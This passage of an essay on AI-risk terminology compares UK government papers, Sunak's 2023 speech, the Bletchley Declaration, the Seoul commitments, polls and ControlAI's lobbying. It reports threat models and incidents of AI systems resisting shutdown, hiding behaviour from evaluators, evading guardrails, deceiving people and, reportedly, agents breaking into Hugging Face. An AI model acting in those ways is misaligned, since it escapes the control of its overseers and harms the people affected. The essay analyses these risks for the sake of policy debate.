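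However, officials learn from tests only about the capabilities being tested. Miotti pointed out that nobody had a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable tests for them. A government could become expert at measuring hacking skill, the only skill the American benchmark of 2026 covered, without getting any closer to deciding whether companies should build superintelligence.

The reply is also a better defence of the measures than of silence about the danger. Running a testing programme doesn't require advisers to conceal how likely they think a catastrophe is. Soares, who wants people to name the real problem without being rude, suggests telling a senator one's honest view and then working together "in areas where our interests overlap". Christiano and Karnofsky did something similar when they promoted modest policies and published their more alarming beliefs, although on forums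 read mostly by other safety advocates. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that anyone who writes a company safety policy or a proposed regulation, but believes a good global pause would be better, should say so in the document itself, where people with influence over policy would see it.

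## Did official documents drop AGI and loss of control?

The main official texts are public, so anyone can check the complaint that "frontier AI" hid the danger. In the last week of October 2023, the British government published two background papers, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about the risks they described. Governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park a few days later, and companies made promises for a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. If the new label had replaced the older concerns, these texts should contain little about AGI, superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

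Some official documents still discussed AGI or loss of control. The UK Government's annex on the future risks of frontier AI discusses AGI and existential risk at length. The main paper it accompanies, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), has a section on loss of control but mentions "AGI" only in its endnotes. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned of "super intelligence". The signed texts, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), use milder language.

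| Document | Words for very advanced AI | Gravest harm | Loss of control | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government discussion paper | "Advanced general-purpose AI agents"; AGI and superintelligence only in the endnotes | Catastrophe; extinction only in the endnotes | A section of its own | None; not a policy position |
| UK Government annex | AGI, with its own section; superintelligence, in one scenario | Existential risk, with its own section | One of eight categories of future risk | None; not a statement of policy |
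| Sunak's speech | "Super intelligence" | Extinction, in a quotation | Humanity could lose control "completely" | A public institute to test models; no rush to regulate |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Frontier AI capabilities" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Issues of control" | States "affirm" and "encourage" |
| UK Government text of the Seoul commitments | Frontier AI models and systems | "Severe risks" | Depends on the risks each company includes | Companies promise to stop if they can't keep risks below their own thresholds |

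### AGI in the annex

The Government Office for Science produced the annex after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The annex includes a glossary entry for AGI and ten paragraphs on it in the main text.

They did not treat the arrival of AGI as inevitable. The experts they spoke to gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts didn't think it was possible. According to a note, these answers did not come from a large or statistically representative survey. Earlier surveys, from 2011 to 2022, had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068, and forecasts on some prediction platforms put AGI much sooner.

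The experts also disagreed about how anyone would get there. Some thought that more computing power, data and money would keep producing breakthroughs with the existing kind of model. Others thought progress would slow without significant advances in model design, algorithms and hardware, and a number held views in between. Officials listed four things that could slow the existing approach: a shortage of computing power even at the leading companies, an end to the regular gains from scale, a shortage of good training data, or weak demand. This list is more useful for policy than the range of dates because a civil servant can monitor all four.

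Officials were suspicious of experts who said AGI was imminent. They wrote that many of these experts had a commercial interest in it, while independent researchers who had studied the implications for years generally couldn't inspect the models. Companies needed investors and large numbers of users, whose data helped improve the models. Officials judged that these incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures".

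Critics of the industry made the same point about the Bletchley summit. A commercial motive is a reason to discount a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Elsewhere in the annex, officials acknowledged that people inside the companies might know more than anyone else about what the next generation of models would do. The best-informed forecasters may therefore have had a commercial interest in their own forecasts. The annex notes both the motive and the expertise without settling how far to trust the forecasts, which was probably the most that outsiders could do in 2023.

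One sentence in the annex seems to confuse AGI with frontier AI. The government used "frontier AI" in its relative sense, so the best models of October 2023 met the definition automatically. Yet according to paragraph 26, future systems would need abilities that those models lacked to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". Most definitions of AGI also require these abilities, so on this reading, a model that fully met the definition of frontier AI would be close to an AGI.

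This may be a drafting slip, since it contradicts the definition given at the start. It is still slight evidence that some people in government thought of "frontier AI" as a future goal as well as the current best models, as one would expect if the term was partly a substitute for "AGI". But the annex is poor evidence that the substitute was meant to hide the term "AGI", which appears in the executive summary, a section heading and the glossary. Officials also discussed AGI in the seven paragraphs before paragraph 36, where they wrote that a focus on it might not be productive.

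### An existential threat that nobody could rule out

Officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, whether through misuse, misalignment or poor control. They added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. The first statement describes the evidence and gives no probability, so readers can accept it whether they think the danger is remote or consider it the most important problem in the world.

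"Highly unlikely" is less definite than it sounds. The annex reproduces a scale that British intelligence analysts use to give such phrases fixed meanings. On that scale, "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20%, and "remote chance" means anything up to 5%. The summary's writers probably weren't using the scale, since the sentence reports what other people thought and the fuller discussion says that many experts give the risk a "very low likelihood". But an official who applied the scale to the executive summary would have come away with a much more alarming number than the writers seem to have intended. It would have been about the same as the figure of more than 10% with which Leahy and Gabe had tried to shock their readers the same week.

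Officials defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse, which isn't quite what safety advocates mean. Societies can collapse and recover, so the definition includes some disasters that are not existential in the usual sense. It also leaves out an outcome that many advocates fear, in which AI systems permanently run the world while people survive in reasonable comfort. Humanity would then have permanently lost its prospects without going extinct, and perhaps without societal collapse.

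The annex sets out three ways a catastrophe might happen:

- An autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company gains a technical lead over its rivals and uses it until its model controls several key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they don't fully understand.

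Only the first of these requires a machine that resists its operators. In the third, people might still have a working off-switch but be unable to use it without causing unacceptable harm. The executive summary nonetheless states that an existential threat would require AI systems to be able to avoid being switched off. People who read only the summary would therefore have had a narrower, and perhaps more comforting, idea of the danger than those who read the whole document.

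Officials also discussed technical measures that might help, including tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down, and limits on the tools a model can use. They suggested that governments could require developers to report the training of large models and carry out safety assessments, though the annex makes no policy recommendations. Experts disagreed about whether anyone could design a reliable way to shut down future systems. Part of the disagreement was over whether such systems would acquire a goal of avoiding shutdown.

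Superintelligence appears in one of five scenarios for 2030, called "Advanced AI on a knife edge". A large company launches a service it describes as AGI, and despite some scepticism the evidence seems to support the claim. Most people are happy with their AI assistants, and some employers have introduced shorter working weeks. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators can't tell whether the results reflect its real behaviour or it recognises the tests and conceals things. Others worry that it could evade its guardrails and improve its own code, which some researchers think might set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence.

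This scenario describes recursive self-improvement and loss of control much as safety advocates would, in a government publication with "frontier AI" in its title. A minister who read the annex would have known what the advocates feared, even though officials stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. Officials wrote the five scenarios so that ministers could test policies against several futures. In another of them, "AI disappoints", progress stalls and investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing.

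The annex's list of contributors helps to explain its range. It includes Connor Leahy, who that same week called tactful advisers liars, and Jack Stilgoe, who thought the risks on the summit's agenda were mostly imaginary. It also includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier and was now Chief AGI Scientist. Officials said the annex did not necessarily reflect any individual contributor's views, but with these contributors they could hardly have left AGI out or presented it as settled.

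### The idea without the word

The annex was an attachment, whereas *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* was the paper the government gave delegates. Its main text drops the older vocabulary but keeps the idea of AGI. One section considers the possible development of "advanced general-purpose, highly autonomous AI agents" that would outperform human experts at most economically valuable work. An endnote to that section quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes the company's aim as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", the charter's definition of AGI. The paper evidently borrowed that definition without using the term in its main text.

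The government paper's main text also uses "catastrophic" where the statement it cites uses "extinction". The paper states that many experts consider losing control of advanced general-purpose AI a real possibility, and that the loss "could be permanent and catastrophic". To support this, an endnote cites the public statement of May 2023 on "the risk of extinction from AI".

These are the clearest cases of substitution in any of the documents, because the original and the replacement are on record together. The drafters replaced AGI with a description of what the systems would do, and extinction with a broader word for harm. Neither replacement was "frontier AI". They gave no reason for either choice. They may have wanted to avoid terms that would put delegates off, or they may have thought a description was clearer than a contested label. The UK Government also sent the paper to a review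 panel that included Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, who take the risk of losing control very seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype. Plain descriptions are easier for such a group to accept, though the panel only commented on the paper and did not endorse the result.

The paper is more open about companies' aims than Andrea Miotti and other advocates might have expected. It says twice that leading companies explicitly aim to build AI with general abilities beyond those of people, and adds that they believe they may succeed within the decade. It cites surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher saw more than a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. It also notes that critics had found fault with these surveys (one had a response rate of 17%) and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect such systems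 within twenty years. It warns that AI systems could speed up AI research, leaving less time to prepare for the risks.

Its section on loss of control is more detailed than anything in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. According to the document, people might hand over control gradually because AI is cheaper or works better, and because competitors who refuse fall behind. Once an economy depends on the systems, taking control back becomes expensive. The document compares this to climate change, where many people can see a problem developing and still find it hard to stop.

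Alternatively, AI systems might actively reduce human control. A system would need both a disposition to do this and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person who gives the system a harmful objective, such as self-preservation, or from goals that its developers never intended. Developers had no reliable way to prevent unintended goals, and a wide range of such goals would be easier to achieve with less human interference.

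To assess the abilities, the drafters looked at existing models. They found some offensive cyber skills and early signs of manipulation, including an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model and afterwards agreed with its opinion considerably more often. No model could copy itself, persist and adapt on the internet without help, although researchers had found that some could perform relevant parts of the task. None of this amounted to a significant risk at the time, and the drafters called loss of control on a catastrophic scale "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

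The main paper kept the term "loss of control" and explained it carefully, but it was less direct about priorities. In the introduction, the government said "the overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" the technology's benefits. A delegate who read only the introduction might have concluded that the government's greatest fear about AI was that the public would reject it. Safety advocates also worry about a permanent loss to future generations, but they expect the technology itself to cause it.

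### What Sunak told the public

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October, the day the discussion paper came out. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), a press release for the occasion, repeatedly described the paper and the coming summit as about "frontier AI". Sunak did not use the word "frontier" in the speech.

Sunak first listed the risks of weapons, terrorism and crime. He then said people might lose control of AI altogether, a danger he described as extreme and very unlikely, and named "super intelligence" as the kind of AI that could cause it. He read out the May statement on extinction in full. His speech therefore used stronger language than his officials had used in the main text of the paper he was launching.

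Sunak's use of "superintelligence" in a televised speech doesn't fit the idea that governments needed the milder term before they could mention the danger. Politicians have more reason than civil servants to fear looking foolish, so a prime minister would have been especially unlikely to use the word there if it had been an embarrassing one in British politics. Sunak did distance himself from it with "sometimes referred to as". He also reassured his audience that people didn't need to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He presented the subject as a matter of honesty, saying he would not hide the risks.

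He argued for action because the consequences would be very serious even if the risk was small and uncertain, and because the developers themselves were among those giving the warning. The measures he announced were moderate. The government would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". He also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the one on climate change, to report on the state of AI science. But he would not rush to regulate, partly because he believed in principle that Britain should encourage innovation and partly because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

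### What governments signed

The summit opened six days later. According to the UK Government (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the declaration. The government described the result as a shared understanding of "the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI".

Sunak had quoted a warning about extinction and spoken of humanity losing control completely. The signatories instead acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase that Chambers highlighted in a report on the summit for Technology Record. They also asked developers to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". "Issues of control" could cover either a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence or a customer-service chatbot that ignores its instructions, and the governments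 that signed did not have to agree on which they meant.

Loss of control therefore stayed in the negotiated text, but in wording so general that nobody had to take a view on how bad it could be. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a diplomatic text, but people who think only of bioweapons or attacks on power grids can use it as easily as people who think of extinction. This is an example of the strategic ambiguity that Eisenberg described, whether or not anyone planned it.

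The verbs are also weak. In the paragraph on companies, the signatories "affirm" that frontier AI developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and "encourage" them to be transparent and accountable. The signatories are most concerned about systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful", which combines the relative and danger-based senses of "frontier AI". The passage does not require governments to test a model, delay a release or limit research.

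It is unclear why the wording became milder between the speech and the declaration. Sunak was speaking for one government and could qualify his remarks at length. The declaration was short and needed the agreement of the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries, which tends to favour wording that none of them objects to. Several of those governments may also have doubted that extinction was a realistic danger. If so, the milder text accurately reflected how far they agreed.

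### What companies promised at Seoul

By the time of the Seoul summit, the danger was described in even more general terms, but the promises to address it were much firmer. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Other organisations had joined by February 2025. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for safety, and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

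Each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks and at what point severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it found adequate ways to reduce them. If it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK Government's press release. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set out their thresholds.

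The promise not to develop a model was a gain for safety advocates, because it went further than a promise not to release a finished one. It resembled the conditional pause that Christiano and Karnofsky had defended in company policies seven months earlier, and it was obtained without anyone having to mention AGI or superintelligence. A company worried about losing control of its models could set a threshold for that risk and be bound by its promise to stop.

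A company that thought loss of control was science fiction could easily have left it out and written a framework about hackers and bioweapons. The press release gives the misuse of technology by bad actors as its example of a risk for companies to measure, and it lets companies set the thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". The commitments were general, which made them easy to sign but also made it hard to accuse a company of breaking them. They also had no legal force. AGORA lists them as a private-sector proposal that has not become law.

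Governments made a separate and more modest agreement at Seoul. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including for models that could help build biological and chemical weapons. This committed them only to work on proposals, whereas the companies had agreed, at least on paper, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

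### Which ideas travelled furthest

Loss of control made it furthest into official documents. The British discussion paper has a section on it, Sunak's speech raised it, and the Bletchley Declaration mentions it briefly. It also reached at least one set of official rules, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which listed evading human control as a dangerous capability. But the idea had changed by then. The British discussion paper described how people could lose control gradually and through their own choices, without any single machine causing it. The American order covered the risk that an individual model might evade control through deception, which is easier for a regulator to test for but is only part of the original concern.

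Official documents also kept catastrophic harm, though not quite as fully. It appears in the declaration and, as "severe risks", in the commitments made at Seoul. Extinction is prominent in the speech, but only in a quotation, and in the annex, but only as part of a definition. Neither text required anyone to act on it. The fullest discussion of AGI is in a document that opens with the words "Not a statement of government policy".

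The texts that discussed the worst outcomes most openly therefore placed the fewest demands on anyone. This is partly because a background paper can explore a possibility that signatories would have to endorse in a signed text. The label "frontier AI" is unlikely to explain this pattern. Officials put it in the title of the annex and still wrote about AGI, superintelligence and societal collapse, while Sunak avoided "frontier" and still announced a programme of testing with no new laws. The largest drop in openness was between documents that one government wrote for itself and documents that others had to sign.

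## Would plainer words have lost officials and the public?

Rishi Sunak spoke publicly about superintelligence in 2023 without any obvious damage to his reputation. But a prime minister has more freedom to choose his subject than an adviser who has half an hour with an official. People who defend "frontier AI" as a tactful substitute think that blunter words would have ended many such meetings early, and that safety advocates got a hearing because of the milder label. If they are right, officials should have become more willing to act after the label came into use, and people who kept using the older words should have struggled to find an audience.

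### What came before the label

The British government announced its AI taskforce in March 2023 and promised it £100 million on 24 April, under the name Foundation Model Taskforce. That day's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about economic growth. Officials planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth. The press release mentioned safety mainly as something businesses and the public would need before they trusted the technology, although the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop.

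By 18 June the emphasis had changed. When the UK government announced Ian Hogarth's appointment, it said the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research" in the months before a global summit on AI safety, and that this research would inform "international guardrails". Officials still talked about opportunities, but they now had a safety programme and a summit where they could present it. This was almost three weeks before the white paper on frontier AI came out and almost three months before the taskforce took its new name.

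The label "frontier AI" can't have caused the turn to safety, because much blunter language came first. Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" appeared in April, followed in May by OpenAI's post on superintelligence and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The statement plainly called the technology "AI" and the harm "extinction", and used neither "frontier" nor "superintelligence".

Alarming language evidently didn't drive ministers away, since they committed to a safety summit within weeks of a public warning about extinction. This order of events doesn't prove that blunt words persuaded them. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and Sunak may have wanted a summit mainly to give Britain an international role.

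The taskforce also did its hardest recruiting under the old name. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in September that its department had employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, when Hogarth arrived in June. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth said such people were among the hardest in the world to hire, given the money and attention going into AI.

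Officials had probably heard "frontier AI" before they adopted it, because the white paper and the Frontier Model Forum had put the phrase into circulation in July, and civil servants may have used it in meetings even earlier. A defender of the label could point to this, but it would be a weaker claim, because a word that a few officials used in passing is a less plausible cause of a £100 million programme than one they put in its name.

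After September, the label "frontier AI" could still have influenced who came to the summit and what other governments would sign. A Chinese minister had used the phrase in 2018, so it probably would not have put off Chinese diplomats, whereas a declaration on superintelligence might have. This is a guess about their reaction, and the Bletchley Declaration could have used "advanced AI" with much the same result.

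### Measures under other names

The European Union and President Biden both imposed duties on developers under names other than "frontier AI", which suggests that governments did not need the phrase to act. Meanwhile, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which had "Frontier" in its full title, and Britain, which did more than any other country to promote the word, has still not passed a law comparable to the EU's.

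These cases show that the label was neither necessary for action nor enough to secure it, but they can't show that it made no difference. The EU began drafting its law before the phrase became popular, an executive order needs no vote, and SB 1047 faced determined opposition from companies and investors. Three measures from three political systems are too few to separate the label's effect from other differences.

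### Experiments on what to call AI

Experiments can do this better, because researchers can change only the name. In an early example, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) studied ten names for systems that make decisions or help people make them, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model".

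In the first of two online studies, each of 397 participants saw one of the names and almost no other information. About four in five lived in Britain. Participants rated how complex, familiar, controllable, human-like and competent the technology was, and how clearly they could picture it. The name affected all six ratings. It accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity, which is unsurprising because people use computers every day and rarely come across a "decision support system". It accounted for 14% of the variation in how controllable the technology seemed. Participants thought computers, computer programs and even robots were easier for people to control than "artificial intelligence".

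Participants also judged whether the system would be better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a person may have led participants to treat every name as meaning "not a human".

The second study gave 622 participants a short story about a worker named Chris, in which a system either told him which machine parts to check in a factory or evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Overall, participants trusted "algorithms", "sophisticated statistical models" and "robots" more than "artificial intelligence", and considered the first two fairer. But "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of any name when the system evaluated Chris's work and the least favourable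 when it assigned his tasks. The names made no difference on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

The experiments support a modest version of the case for tact. People form different impressions from different names, including impressions of control, which matters a great deal to safety advocates. But the effect disappeared for some questions and reversed for others, and it was easiest to find when participants knew little beyond the name. An official who reads a full briefing knows much more, so the label may matter most in places like an email's subject line, before the reader has seen an explanation.

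Langer and colleagues did not test "frontier AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence", and their participants were members of the public, not officials. Those terms would be harder to test because they refer to different things. An "algorithm" and a "computer program" can be the same piece of software, but companies already sell frontier models and only hope to build superintelligence. If people were more frightened of superintelligence, they might be reacting to the technology rather than its name. For a fair test, researchers would have to describe one future system in detail, give it different names, and compare people's reactions.

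### Polls that name superintelligence

Polls are a cruder test, but some of them do use the word that people feared might put the public off. The Future of Life Institute, which had an obvious interest in the result, released one with its call for a ban in October 2025. According to figures quoted in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post about the call, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop "superhuman AI" until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

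In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Oliver Guest had expected "superintelligence" to be polarising, but a nine-point gap is small for American politics. But the question combined two policies, so it is unclear how many respondents wanted the ban and how many wanted only the pause.

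*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late October, shortly before the midterm elections, more than half of American voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Polls that use milder or more general wording find similar levels of worry. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, although a professor at the university noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others.

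Support doesn't collapse when pollsters use the word "superintelligence", which suggests that the word doesn't strongly repel the public. But these surveys differ in their questions, dates and samples, so a moderate effect could go unnoticed. Answering a poll also takes little effort, so respondents who find the word silly may still say they oppose building superintelligence.

Two polls suggest that "superintelligence" may have an advantage over "frontier AI". The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet most voters in the Data for Progress poll supported a law that would permanently stop one kind of AI. These views are compatible if people see superintelligence as different from the AI they use at work. Campaigners can't make that distinction as easily with "frontier AI",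 because the term covers products that many voters like.

The science-fiction association that advisers feared hasn't gone away. The Los Angeles Times article calls loss of control "once the stuff of science fiction", and Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for it, brought up *The Terminator* himself. "People relate to that," he said. His biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but the film helped him talk about loss of control too. He is only one respondent, but the association may help voters understand the argument even if it embarrasses civil servants.

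### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

The public doesn't write AI policy, so evidence about lawmakers is more relevant to the claim that blunt words would have alienated officials. Most of that evidence comes from ControlAI, the group for which Andrea Miotti wrote his 2023 proposals. ControlAI says it informs lawmakers "without mincing words", and it has a strong incentive to present this approach as a success.

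García Martínez gives the fullest account in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026, she held more than 150 meetings in Britain, 140 of which were first briefings. She met the politicians in 126 of those briefings and only their staff in the rest. Of the whole group, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

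ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement with the word "extinction" in its first sentence and "superintelligent AI" in its second paragraph. It showed the text to several staffers and MPs, who all predicted that nobody would "add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

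This is the best available test of the advice to avoid blunt language, because people who knew Parliament made a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong. They may have been right about the early stage, though. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, since a politician who signed early took a bigger risk. Between about ten and fifty, support grew steadily with each briefing. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Lawmakers seem to have worried less about the word itself than about being alone in using it.

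The statement is also more tactful than it first appears. On extinction, its signatories only report that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company leaders have called the risk from AI a global priority, much as Sunak did when he read out the same warning. They directly assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", as a defence committee might put it. They also praise specialised AI for its contribution to medicine and growth. ControlAI worded the request itself in less frightening, more familiar terms. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for "the most powerful AI systems", a phrase very close to the relative sense of "frontier AI".

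lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the total at 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster. Around 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. For example, a campaign for a climate and nature law had won 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, and one for a referendum on EU membership had won 87 MPs in a year.

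The comparison is useful for a donor deciding which campaign to fund, but it is weak evidence about vocabulary because all eight campaigns were about other subjects. Testing whether the word "superintelligence" lost ControlAI any support would require comparing it with an equally energetic team that talked about "frontier AI" to similar politicians. The 48.5% rate also covers only people who agreed to a meeting. It leaves out any lawmaker who deleted the invitation because it mentioned superintelligence, which is the kind of person defenders of tact have in mind. The signatories make up about 9% of all British parliamentarians, though ControlAI has not briefed most of the others.

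These were not the officials who run AI policy, either. lgonza counted at least 530 recorded meetings between British ministers and the AI industry over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI, which had also briefed the prime minister's office. Backbench MPs and peers can sign a statement without having to carry it out. The supporters listed on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI under Sunak, when the government was using "frontier AI". He signed a statement about superintelligence after leaving government.

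The same pattern appeared in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the proposed law was not the right approach. It could reject the policy without objecting to the word, so its refusal doesn't show that milder language would have worked. But ControlAI has so far shown only that blunt language can win over people who are free to speak, and it is still unclear whether it moves people who have to answer for the consequences.

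There is less evidence from outside Britain. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and that more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. One of its staff met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and the Canadian Parliament then held hearings on the subject. This suggests that the British result wasn't unique to one legislature, though the evidence comes from the same campaign.

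### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

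The more interesting claim is that the call to prohibit superintelligence drew broad support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the actor Stephen Fry and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Many of these people have reputations to protect, and few had a professional reason to know the literature on AI risk. In 2023 an adviser might well have expected them to find "superintelligence" too strange to put their names to.

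People choose whether to sign an open letter, so we can't tell from the signatures how many others the word put off. The organisers don't publish a count of people who declined. Most of the political figures who signed were out of office, like ControlAI's best-known supporters. Journalists still handled the term carefully. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) calls it "so-called" superintelligence and a "hypothetical stage" of AI. Sunak had distanced himself from the word in much the same way two years earlier.

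The statement also gives some reason to doubt that a broad coalition needs a vague or gentle label. Its central demand doesn't mention extinction or give any other reason for the ban, so people could support it for different reasons. A religious leader may sign because they believe nobody should try to build a superior mind, a trade unionist because they worry about jobs, and Hinton because he thinks people could lose control of AI. This is the "unified diversity" that Eisenberg described, but it formed around a word that advisers had considered too alarming.

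But signing a statement does not make it policy. Semafor noted that the same institute called in March 2023 for a six-month halt to AI training, and that Silicon Valley did not heed it. The companies have also kept trying to build superintelligence since October 2025.

At least one politician now finds the word "superintelligence" attractive. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he uses the term for all AI, including ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes the change as an attempt to fix a branding problem, and quotes the order's praise for the technology's "limitless opportunities". This gives some support to Guest's other warning, that dramatic terms may make people want the technology, and suggests that officials can stop finding a word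 embarrassing without becoming more cautious.

### Did the milder word prepare the ground?

Defenders of tact can fairly reply that the success of plain speech in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence that it would have worked earlier. By then, AI models could do far more than at the time of the Bletchley summit, and politicians had spent two years hearing about frontier AI. Someone who would have dismissed superintelligence in 2022 might have listened in 2025 because the danger looked closer, or because the milder term had made the subject respectable.

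Advocates of plain speech partly agree about the first of these causes. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, in September 2026 with alerting lawmakers. Coxon had warned that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti also mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* also presents the British proposal for a ban as following that attack and similar incidents at Anthropic. García Martínez, writing earlier in the year, gave some of the credit to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

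The incidents of summer 2026 may well have helped win support for the ban in September, but they can't have produced the signatures that came before them. ControlAI had 125 signatories by early May, about two months before the attack, and the Statement on Superintelligence had appeared the previous October. It remains plausible that better models had a more gradual effect, which would be harder to detect.

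ControlAI must know when each supporter signed, and those dates could probably help show why support grew. If events persuaded lawmakers, signatures should cluster after major incidents or striking new models. If García Martínez is right that support spread from one politician to another, new signatures should depend mainly on how many colleagues had already signed. Her account suggests that growth accelerated up to February 2026. The later trend is less clear, because Fortune (2026) still reported more than 125 supporters at the end of July, nearly three months after the total had reached 125.

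There is less evidence that "frontier AI" prepared lawmakers. If it had, many should have known about the danger before ControlAI arrived. García Martínez says that many were unfamiliar with it only a year earlier, and might at first find it outlandish. They were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to. ControlAI also says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. As a campaign group, ControlAI has an incentive to exaggerate how little lawmakers knew. But if these accounts are roughly accurate, two years of official talk about frontier AI had taught ordinary parliamentarians very little about loss of control.

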